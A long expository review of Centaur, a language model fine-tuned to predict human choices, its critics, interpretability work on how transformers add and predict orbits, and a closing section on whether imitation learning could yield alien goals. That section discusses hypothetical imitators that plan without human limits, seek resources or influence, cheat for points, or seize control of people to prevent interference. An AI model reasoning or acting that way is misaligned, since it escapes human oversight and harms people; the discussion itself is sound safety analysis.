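Training changes only L₁ and L₂, and α scales their effect. If W is a square grid with 8,000 rows, it has 64 million weights. L₁ has 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 8,000 columns, so together they have 128,000 weights. Across the whole network, the adapters added about 100 million parameters, an increase of 0.15%.

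This extra training, known as fine-tuning, went through the data once and took about five days on a single processor. It minimized the negative log-likelihood of only the keys people pressed, not the rest of the text. Centaur was therefore trained twice to imitate people, first from what they wrote and then from what they chose.

### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on the choices of 90% of the participants and tested it on the choices of the other 10%. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 cognitive and statistical models. They also tested it on experiments that differ from those in Psych-101. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, which are comparable only within a row because experiments differ in how many answers they allow.

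| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that a model gave the observed choices a probability of about 64%, and a score of 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

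The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Adding a third slot machine was a fairly mild change for Centaur, because Psych-101 also includes games with more than three machines. The cognitive model, whose parameters came from a two-machine game, did only a little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10. The logical reasoning test in the last row is the most demanding, because Psych-101 has no problems of that kind. In six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, Centaur clearly beat Llama in five and roughly tied with it in the sixth.

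The comparison with cognitive models favours Centaur in one respect. Each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur's input includes all of a person's earlier choices in the session, so its predictions can adjust to that person. But fitting a cognitive model to a more suitable experiment does not close the gap. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.59 for a mixture of planning and habit fitted to other people in the magic-carpet study, well behind Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better).

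### Letting Centaur play alone

These scores all come from predicting a person's next choice from that person's actual earlier choices. The choice kernel also did well at that, but it never reacted to a reversal when it was run on its own earlier choices instead. Binz and colleagues therefore also tested Centaur this way in three tasks.

In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and have either one or six free choices after four instructed ones. Trying the less familiar machine is more worthwhile with six choices left, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people 52.8, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In another task, participants predicted the moves of other players. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other players were people and 35% when they were artificial agents. Human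 participants had also found the artificial agents harder to predict.

In the two-step task, Centaur's simulated players ranged from pure habit learners to pure planners, distributed much as people are. This is good evidence that Centaur reproduces the variety in human behaviour, but weaker evidence about its mechanism, because analyses of this task can mistake habit learners for planners and vice versa.

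Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, got less favourable results from three tasks of their own:

| Task | Predicting the next choice | Playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two slot machines that swap odds halfway | better than Llama | weak reaction to the swap |
| Horizon task | about as good as a cognitive model | no clear effect of the number of choices left |
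| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | worse than a cognitive model | many more errors than people |

In the first task, some of Centaur's simulated players kept choosing the same machine after it stopped being the better one. Llama responded more clearly to the change, although it predicted choices less accurately. The card test, which was not in Psych-101, requires people to work out an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur more often kept using an old rule and more often abandoned a correct one.

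The slot-machine result does not directly show how far Centaur departs from people, because the choices to be predicted came from a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner. Another weakness is that the odds swapped only once, whereas they swapped several times in the experiment Centaur had learned from. Still, people normally change machines a few trials after a swap, so a simulated player that never changes is a poor substitute for a person.

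The two teams' results for the horizon task are harder to reconcile. Binz and colleagues compared total winnings and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine at each point in the game. A player can have the right total winnings but explore at the wrong times, which may explain part of the disagreement. A psychologist using Centaur to try out an experiment should therefore check the specific effect the experiment is meant to measure.

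### Instructions and earlier choices

Other critics suspected that Centaur predicts choices without making much use of the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J after the marker that precedes every choice.

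With no instructions or with the misleading ones, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and beat Llama on two. When the prompt contained only the choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four. Centaur did significantly worse with each changed prompt than with the original. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

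The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it seems. The rest of the prompt still described each trial and showed the keys people had pressed in the real experiment, where nobody had told them always to press J. Anyone trying to predict these people's next choice would soon ignore the instruction. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, and following the instruction would have made its predictions worse. A fairer test would also give people an unusual instruction, such as to lose as many points as possible, and check whether Centaur's predictions change in the same way as their behaviour.

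The result from prompts containing only the choice history is more informative. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise found that Centaur keeps much of its accuracy with these prompts. Past choices can reveal a lot about a task. If somebody has chosen the left slot machine eight times in a row, it has probably been paying out, and they will probably choose it again. A model can predict this without any information about the payouts, so accurate predictions in such a task are poor evidence that it represents how people learn from payouts.

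But earlier choices also carry information about the person, so using them is not necessarily a shortcut. Someone who has refused every risky gamble so far is likely to refuse the next one, and a good model of that person should use this. Binz and colleagues measured how much this information improves Centaur's predictions in choices13k, the large collection of gambles, and in an experiment where people chose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. With the full history, Centaur scored well above the usual estimate of the noise ceiling, which assumes that earlier answers do not help to predict later ones. When it had to predict each answer without that history, it did only about as well as the cognitive models and reached roughly half the estimated ceiling. Centaur's advantage in these two experiments therefore came largely from the same person's earlier choices.

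### Removing one part of the prompt at a time

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation on many more experiments. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 by nearly the same recipe as Centaur and removed information from the prompts in stages. For each stage they calculated the retention

R = (ln k − score with the changed prompt) / (ln k − score with the full prompt)

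where the scores are negative log-likelihoods and k is the number of possible answers. Random guessing scores ln k, so R is 1 if the change does no harm and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. With two possible answers, ln k is 0.69. If a model scores 0.49 with the full prompt and 0.59 with the changed one, it has retained half of its advantage over guessing. The table gives averages over eight models and 27 experiments.

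| What the prompt contains | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague phrases in place of what people saw and the results they got | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

The last two kinds of prompt also kept a minimal statement of the possible answers. In the third kind, a phrase such as "some points" replaced the number of points, but the sentences kept their form. The models did worse than guessing on these prompts. The change would have made little difference if the models had relied on the pattern of the text and the earlier choices.

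This step accounts for 75.7% of the total fall from 1.00 to −0.26. Oh and Gobet describe that figure in their abstract as the share of learned information that masking destroys, but the step removed almost all of the models' original advantage over guessing.

The result rules out a pure shortcut as a general explanation for these models, at least on average. It fits the earlier findings. Oh and Gobet also found that removing the instructions did little harm, and that choices alone were enough in two tasks Xie and Zhu had examined. Liu and Ding had tested Centaur on the tasks where it was strongest, which may not be typical.

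However, the negative values suggest that missing information was not the only problem. A model that lacked information could spread its predictions evenly and score zero. To score below zero, it has to give too little probability to what people chose, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in its training. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the prompts were strange. A model trained from the start on choices alone would give a better estimate of how much choices can predict. The results also apply to Centaur only by analogy, because Oh and Gobet ran these tests on their own models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

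In a second test, they shuffled the order of a person's earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the predictions changed. In the THINGS odd-one-out task, where the order of earlier trials carries no information, the fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed. The predictions did change in an experiment on delayed rewards, where each offer depended on the person's previous answer, so shuffling produced sequences that could never have occurred. This suggests that the models do not apply the same rule about recent choices everywhere, although the evidence comes from only two experiments.

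### Models that tie until the task changes

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models. The clearest comparison is among eight of them, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, which had the same adapter size and a context window long enough for nearly all of each session. Oh and Gobet tested these eight on new participants in Psych-101 experiments and on 18 experiments from a later collection, Psych-201, that none of the models had been trained on. They averaged the scores over tasks, so the results are not comparable with the 0.44 that Binz and colleagues reported for Centaur.

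| | Psych-101, new people | 18 unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight models | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Difference | 0.028 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, not fine-tuned | 0.647 | 0.869 |

A difference of 0.028 means that the best model typically gave the observed choices about 3% more probability than the worst one, and a difference of 0.244 means about 28% more. On Psych-101, Oh and Gobet's own copy of Centaur scored 0.524, in the middle of the eight models, although it has at least five times as many parameters as any of them. With larger adapters, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters matched it.

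Because the eight models tied on Psych-101, we can't use these data to determine which is closest to people. The models had still learned different things, since they made different predictions about the new experiments. They agreed only within the range of the original tests, like Flanagan's machine, which seemed to copy its input for the numbers 1 to 5. Here the new tests came from real experiments with people, so we can also use them to see which models transfer better.

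The spread outside Psych-101 seems to come mostly from what the models had learned before fine-tuning. A tenfold larger Qwen3 model was better on the unseen experiments by 0.118 before fine-tuning and by 0.104 after it. On Psych-101, fine-tuning reduced the larger model's advantage from 0.062 to 0.014. On Psych-101, all fourteen fine-tuned models also beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on the unseen experiments.

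Adding more participants would probably not change this by much. The largest Qwen3 model improved by 0.016 when Oh and Gobet first doubled the training data, but by only 0.008 at the fourth doubling. They think adding new kinds of experiment would help more, but they could not measure this because they kept all 160 experiments in every subset.

Better transfer doesn't show that a model works the way people do. A larger language model may have learned more about people and games from its training text, and may use that information in ways that no participant would.

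### Why assistants predict people less well

Psych-201 holds 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and covers more countries, ages and kinds of experiment than Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses Psych-201 to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests or reasons through problems.

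Post-training made nearly every model worse at predicting people. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by the spread of the data, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the effect for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people over the same generations.

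The assistant guessed people's choices correctly less often than the base model, so overconfidence can't fully explain its worse score. If it were only too confident in one answer where people vary, its most likely answer would stay the same, and it would guess correctly as often as the base model. The assistant's disadvantage was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's reasoning biases from text, and that training for correct answers removes them.

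Further training does not have to reduce a model's fit to human behavior. Centaur's fine-tuning is a form of post-training, and on Psych-201 tasks it had not learned from, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, with an average effect size of 0.28. This is the closest its developers have come to answering the criticism that it only works on the experiments it was trained on. The result does not contradict Namazova and colleagues' findings, because predicting a person's next choice is easier than playing through a task alone.

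The researchers also added personal details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, gender, nationality and education. This hardly changed how well any model predicted that participant's choices, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02. A person's earlier choices in an experiment seem to be far more useful for prediction than a description of the person.

### Estimating how predictable people are

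A black-box model can help psychologists even if its mechanism is nothing like a person's. Oh and Gobet propose using models like theirs to estimate the noise ceiling of an experiment. If a psychologist's theory scores much worse than such a model, people's behaviour must contain regularities that the theory has missed. The cases where the two differ most suggest where to look, as they did when Peterson and colleagues studied gambles.

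Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in this way. In an experiment they reanalysed, people chose between two products after seeing whether four experts of differing reliability had rated each one well. Given the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The table compares models by the Akaike information criterion, a score based on the log-likelihood with a penalty for each fitted parameter, where lower scores are better.

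| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Count the good ratings, use the best expert for ties | 181.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |
| Blend of counting and trusting the more reliable experts | 71.7 |

The researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur most outperformed the first rule. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had favoured it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted blend of its two parts gave a model that fits as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

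A model's score is only a lower bound on how predictable people are, because a better model could score higher. Eight models of very different sizes reached nearly the same score on Psych-101, which suggests they were close to the ceiling, though they may also share a weakness from being trained in the same way. The models differed widely on kinds of experiment not in Psych-101, and Oh and Gobet regard estimates of predictability there as untested.

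### Human limits

In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues object to treating Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind. They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that these mechanisms rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to repeat actions more because they go unrewarded. A network like Centaur could learn to predict either pattern if its training data contained it. Bowers and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025).

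Memory is the clearest example. People can keep only about three or four items in mind at once, whereas Centaur's input can hold a whole session of several hundred trials without any of it fading. Centaur can reproduce human forgetting where the training data contain it. But nothing in its design makes it forget, so there is little reason to expect human memory limits in tasks where the training data do not show them.

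Orr and colleagues argue that the procedure used to train Centaur on human choices would also have worked on choices made by something else. Centaur's developers can cite its failure to predict artificial agents as a sign that it is specific to people, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the result concerns Centaur after it was trained on human choices.

They also say that Centaur "isn't even wrong", because if its predictions had failed, nobody would have known which idea about the mind to reject. This seems a fair criticism of Centaur as a theory, though its predictions can certainly be wrong, as the card test showed. Their argument that Centaur has 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in the data is weaker, because fine-tuning changed only about 100 million of those parameters, or ten per choice, and the main scores come from people who were not in the training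 data.

Orr and colleagues raise another problem, which nobody has tested. Most people in these experiments saw colours, shapes or moving screens and had to respond in real time, while Centaur gets a written record. In a task where people press a button for one colour and hold back for another, the record just names the colours. People who did the task from this text might make different mistakes and use different mental processes. If so, Centaur would have learned to predict the results of one task from a description of another.

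Response times raise a similar issue. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer on trials where Centaur spread its probability more evenly over the possible answers, and that this evenness predicted response times better than the same measure from Llama or the cognitive models. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the measure is calculated entirely from Centaur's choice probabilities. It tracks which choices people find hard, but Centaur does the same amount of computation for a hard choice as for an easy one.

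### Brain scans in the two-step task

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression that predicted brain activity from Centaur's internal activity, then tested it on a held-out part of the session. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, even though Centaur was not trained on brain data. The highest average correlation was about 0.37.

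The improvement may not come from a more human way of making decisions. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the hand players used to press the buttons. The researchers point out that Centaur may do well there simply because it is good at predicting which button people will press. It also did better than Llama in regions that respond to reward, which is harder to explain by button presses alone. In a second data set, from five people reading sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007.

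Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that ordinary language models can match Centaur on both choices and brain data. For the choices, they gave five models a description of the two-step task and a reference file. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the file listed which options would pay out on the current trial, which no human player could have known. Without this information, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, little or no better than guessing, which scores 0.69. The experiment is therefore not evidence that ordinary language models predict these choices as well as Centaur.

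For the brain data, Da Pelo and colleagues asked three models to write down a number for the activity of each of 14 brain regions at every decision. The correlations with people's real activity were between 0.86 and 0.93. But the instructions included an example of such a list, and if some regions are always more active than others, a model could get a high correlation by writing a similar list each time. They acknowledge this and say that their figures are not comparable with Centaur's. Their result is a good reason to be wary of correlations across regions, but Binz and colleagues predicted how activity within each region changed over the session, which is harder.

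Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur against four features of human learning in the two-step task, and credited it with only one, retaining information between the first choice and the result. They gave it no credit for planning because it has no explicit mechanism for combining the odds of reaching each screen with what the screens are worth. But they did not examine its internal activity, and a network can learn a calculation that nobody built into it. They also denied it credit for learning from feedback because its parameters stay fixed during the task. Its predictions can still change as results accumulate in the prompt, so the fixed parameters show only that it learns by a different route from people.

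Centaur differs from people in having fixed parameters and a perfect record of past trials, both of which follow from how it was built. The tests with altered prompts show that Centaur uses more than earlier choices, and that smaller models trained in the same way depend heavily on what people saw and what results they got. The tests don't show what Centaur does with this information. In the product experiment, for instance, a simple blend of two rules fits people's choices as well as Centaur does, but nobody knows whether Centaur computes anything similar. Binz and colleagues suggested looking for the answer in Centaur's internal activity, but left that work for later studies.

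## Accurate predictors whose internal workings were examined

Researchers have made more progress in examining networks that do two simpler tasks, addition and predicting planetary motion, than in examining Centaur, because they know which procedure to look for in those tasks. These networks are transformers, like Centaur and most other language models.

### Two paths to 95

People learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding the 6 and the 9, writing down 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens to get 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, also answers 95. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model computes this answer.

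A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to approximate the output of the model's neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature in this sense is a unit that often responds to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6. To see what the features did in addition, the researchers plotted their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then followed the contributions of active features back from the answer and found two main paths:

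1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path fixes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, but neither path carries a 1.

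The network needs the intermediate feature for a pair of endings because it can't compute the sum of two digits in one step. A feature is active when its total input, a contribution u from the first digit plus a contribution v from the second, is above some threshold. Suppose one feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two sums add up to u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3), and so do the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of these last two inputs must therefore also be above the threshold, so the feature is also active for a sum that isn't 5.

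A path through the second network is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing activity in the original. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the size path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the account does not predict every result exactly.

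The model uses the same features outside arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the answer to a familiar sum.

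When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, even though it is good evidence of how people describe addition.

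Correct answers also can't show which of the two methods was used, but mistakes might. Forgetting to carry makes the answer ten too low, and can happen only when the last digits add up to ten or more. If the two-path method's size estimate were off by more than five, the answer would be ten too high or ten too low, whatever the digits.

The tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the second network only partly captures the original.

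### Rules of thumb or trigonometry

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a quite different account of addition, based on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. The researchers ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one neuron's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer probabilities shifted. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for good arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. Many of the neurons raised the scores of answers that fitted their pattern.

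Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many rules of thumb that each push slightly towards the right answer. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other rules still supported the answer. On average, more rules applied to problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

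Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number a by its size together with the pairs

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives the number's position on a dial that makes one full turn every T. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as the table shows for 36 + 59.

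| Dial | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° after a full turn | 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

To test whether the models use this representation, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with its activity from another sum. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Inserting only the part that the dials and the size describe, which takes nine numbers to specify, raised it by 7.21.

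GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain why the accounts differ. Much of the difference is in how the studies describe what they found. One account would describe a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as following a rule of thumb, while the other would describe it as reading the T = 10 dial. Haiku's two paths also fit both descriptions, since a rough reading of the T = 100 dial would give the approximate size of the sum.

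The accounts do disagree about whether a general procedure produces the sum. The models might combine the angles with an identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which works for every pair of numbers. Or they might have separate features for many particular combinations, as Haiku does for pairs of endings. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the first but could not isolate this step in the network, and they accept that the dials may be only one of several methods the models use.

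Whether a model learns to carry may depend on its training. The models in both studies treat a number of up to three digits as a single symbol, so they do not receive the separate digits used in school addition. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained on multiplication in a suitable format, that represents the carry explicitly. According to the paper, this is compatible with the rules of thumb in large language models, because their training data never forced them to carry systematically. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) instead proposes that language models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and round it, with some noise.

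### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The second task concerns physics rather than human behaviour. It is useful because researchers simulated the data from a known law, whereas nobody knows the full process behind a human choice.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues generated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet doesn't move.

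Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on examples of this force and had it predict the force in other cases. A search program then looked for a formula that related those predictions to the masses and the distance. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came from a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

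A broader test used 100 small sets of examples, each for learning a different simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. A model that relies on these variables should make similar predictions for orbits where the variables are similar, but the transformer's predictions for such orbits often differed.

These are behavioural tests of what a model learns easily from a few new examples, and they do not look inside the network. The usual way to look inside is with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from the network's activity. Vafa and colleagues point out that probes may recover several different descriptions of a situation from the same activity without showing which one the network uses.

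The researchers also trained transformers on records of Othello games. The move the model ranked highest was legal 99.9% of the time. They then trained models further to reconstruct the board, and analysed one example in detail, which used another type of network. Its reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The original training required only the legal moves, so it did little to make the network distinguish boards that allow the same ones.

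One objection to the orbit result is that Newton's formula needs the planet's mass, which a light planet's path does not reveal. The comparison method received the masses, while the transformer saw only positions. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the transformer the force at two points on each test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both masses affect how the bodies move, and the formula was still wrong.

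*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the way the transformer received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. A probe could recover the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A network without accurate positions can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

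Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers as coordinates and adding noise to the past positions. They varied how many past positions the network could use. The table gives the R² with which probes recovered two kinds of quantity from each network.

| Past positions | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

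A network given a long record of positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as in the astronomer Johannes Kepler's geometry, while one given only two positions seems to calculate the force. The ellipse method predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately, so someone choosing between the networks by their predictions would pick the one whose method is further from Newton's.

These results explain the failure differently but do not refute it. They suggest that a network can learn a coherent alternative to Newton's law, whereas Vafa and colleagues concluded that theirs behaved as if it used a patchwork of rules. But the evidence for ellipses comes from new networks trained on simplified data, so the original transformer may not have learned ellipses either. The values near 0.9 also illustrate the problem with probes, which recover much of the force even from the network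 that probably does not rely on it.

Liu's post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* concludes that many internal models can perform equally well when the only task is to predict orbits. More varied tasks would rule some of them out. For example, a model that continues an ellipse can predict the path of a planet around its sun but not chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still hold.

### Several explanations for one answer

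Changing an intermediate step can distinguish mechanisms that give the same answers, because each would produce a different result after the change. Suppressing one feature revealed Haiku's two paths, which correct sums alone could not have shown, however many there were. More than one explanation may still pass such a test.

Suppose that three parts of a network each add 2 points to the right answer's score, and the network gives that answer if the score is at least 3. Removing any one part leaves 4 points, so the output stays the same and no single part looks necessary. Any two parts are enough, so a researcher looking for the smallest set that produces the right answer could report any of three pairs.

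In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that language models generally have several combinations of parallel mechanisms that can each handle a task. For example, when Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, a two-step route through Texas works alongside a shortcut. Replacing the Texas features with California features changes the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the two-step route affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the shortcut.

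An explanation can also cover too little of the task. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) objects that nobody has found a part of a language model that, when changed, correctly changes both the digits of a sum and the carry. The parts researchers have identified so far might therefore be incidental to how the models add.

Another uncertainty is that a different list of rules might have fitted the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves and counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with the problems the rule covered.

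Interventions can rule out candidate explanations even when they don't identify a unique one. Haiku's answer of 98 is hard to explain if the model used only the addition method taught in school. Researchers have used similar interventions on features linked to the personas that a language model can adopt. But if several mechanisms support the same answer on familiar prompts, a different one may determine the answer on unfamiliar prompts. Researchers would have to repeat the interventions on those prompts to find out.

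## The dispute over whether an imitator of people could have alien goals

Researchers disagree about whether training a system only to imitate people could give it an alien goal. Most of their arguments are about which mechanisms such training should favour. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by a method no school teaches, which is harmless because it gives the right sum. A network that learned to plan by imitating people might also plan in its own way, and that could matter more because plans are made to achieve goals.

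### A planner with no horizon

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gives an argument in three steps:

1. People's decisions come partly from planning. A flexible learner that prefers simple explanations and imitates these decisions well should therefore acquire something like a planning process.
2. It probably won't acquire exactly the same process.
3. It may therefore plan in ways people do not, and gather resources or influence because these help with almost any plan.

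In Krueger's example, a person plans a limited number of steps ahead and an imitator has no such limit. Suppose the person looks five steps ahead and ignores everything later. The offers in the table are invented.

| Offer | Person | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points at step 1, or 6 at step 4 | 6 points | 6 points |
| 5 points at step 2, or 4 at step 3 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 3 points at step 2, or 10 at step 8 | 3 points | 10 points |

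The person and the imitator agree on every task that ends within five steps, so no number of short tasks can tell them apart, but a single long task nearly can. Under the exp(β × value) choice rule with β = 1, the person takes the 3 points with 95% probability and the imitator with 0.09%. If the person takes them, the negative log probability of that choice is 0.05 under a model with the right horizon and 7.0 under one with no horizon.

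If one training example in 1,000 is a long task, the missing horizon worsens the average score by less than 0.01, which is easy to overlook when comparing models. But ten million training examples would include 10,000 long tasks, and training on each one would push the network towards the right horizon. The missing horizon is therefore a problem mainly when long tasks are absent from the data or extremely rare.

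One could also say that both planners want points and differ only in foresight. Krueger's other example, a limit on how much the person wants, is a clearer case of an alien goal. Suppose someone is content with 100 points, and no training task offers more than 50. An imitator that wants as many points as possible will make the same choices on those tasks. If both could then get a million points by cheating the other players, the person would have little reason to cheat, but the imitator would still want the extra points.

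Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that developers could choose networks that can't plan. In the discussion of his post, he added that people tend to think supervised learning is safe because it only improves a system's response to the current input and gives the system no built-in reason to influence the world. He thought this view was partly right but could create false confidence, because a system that imitates planners may still act as if it wanted to influence the world.

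A critic objected that a slightly wrong copy of human planning would be about as dangerous as a human. Krueger replied that he was worried about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than human planning. In the example, "take whatever gives the most points" is a shorter rule than the same rule with a five-step limit.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer that human data contradict this simpler rule almost everywhere. For most aims, a planner of unlimited ability would first gain control over other people so that nobody could interfere. No human has ever acted on such a plan, even when taking great care. A learner able to take over the world should also be able to notice that the people in its data don't plan this way.

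This is a good reply to the idea that an imitator would learn perfect planning, but it doesn't rule out a planner only somewhat more far-sighted than people, whose choices would rarely differ from theirs. Krueger also suggested that a network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits of human planning. That would create a dangerous period during training, but the finished system could still be a good imitator.

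Cohen and Hutter also consider the possibility that everything people did in some situations was optimal. A network might then learn to imitate people in general but act optimally in those situations. They reply that a predictor has to account for the whole dataset, and that one rule for all of it is simpler than a rule with exceptions. They are right that the single rule is simpler, since an exception makes a rule longer, but their argument doesn't show how much simpler it is.

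### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's writer could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A language model that reads the page from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, no known method can do this in a reasonable time. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a scientific paper after doing an experiment, but a model has to predict those results without having done the experiment.

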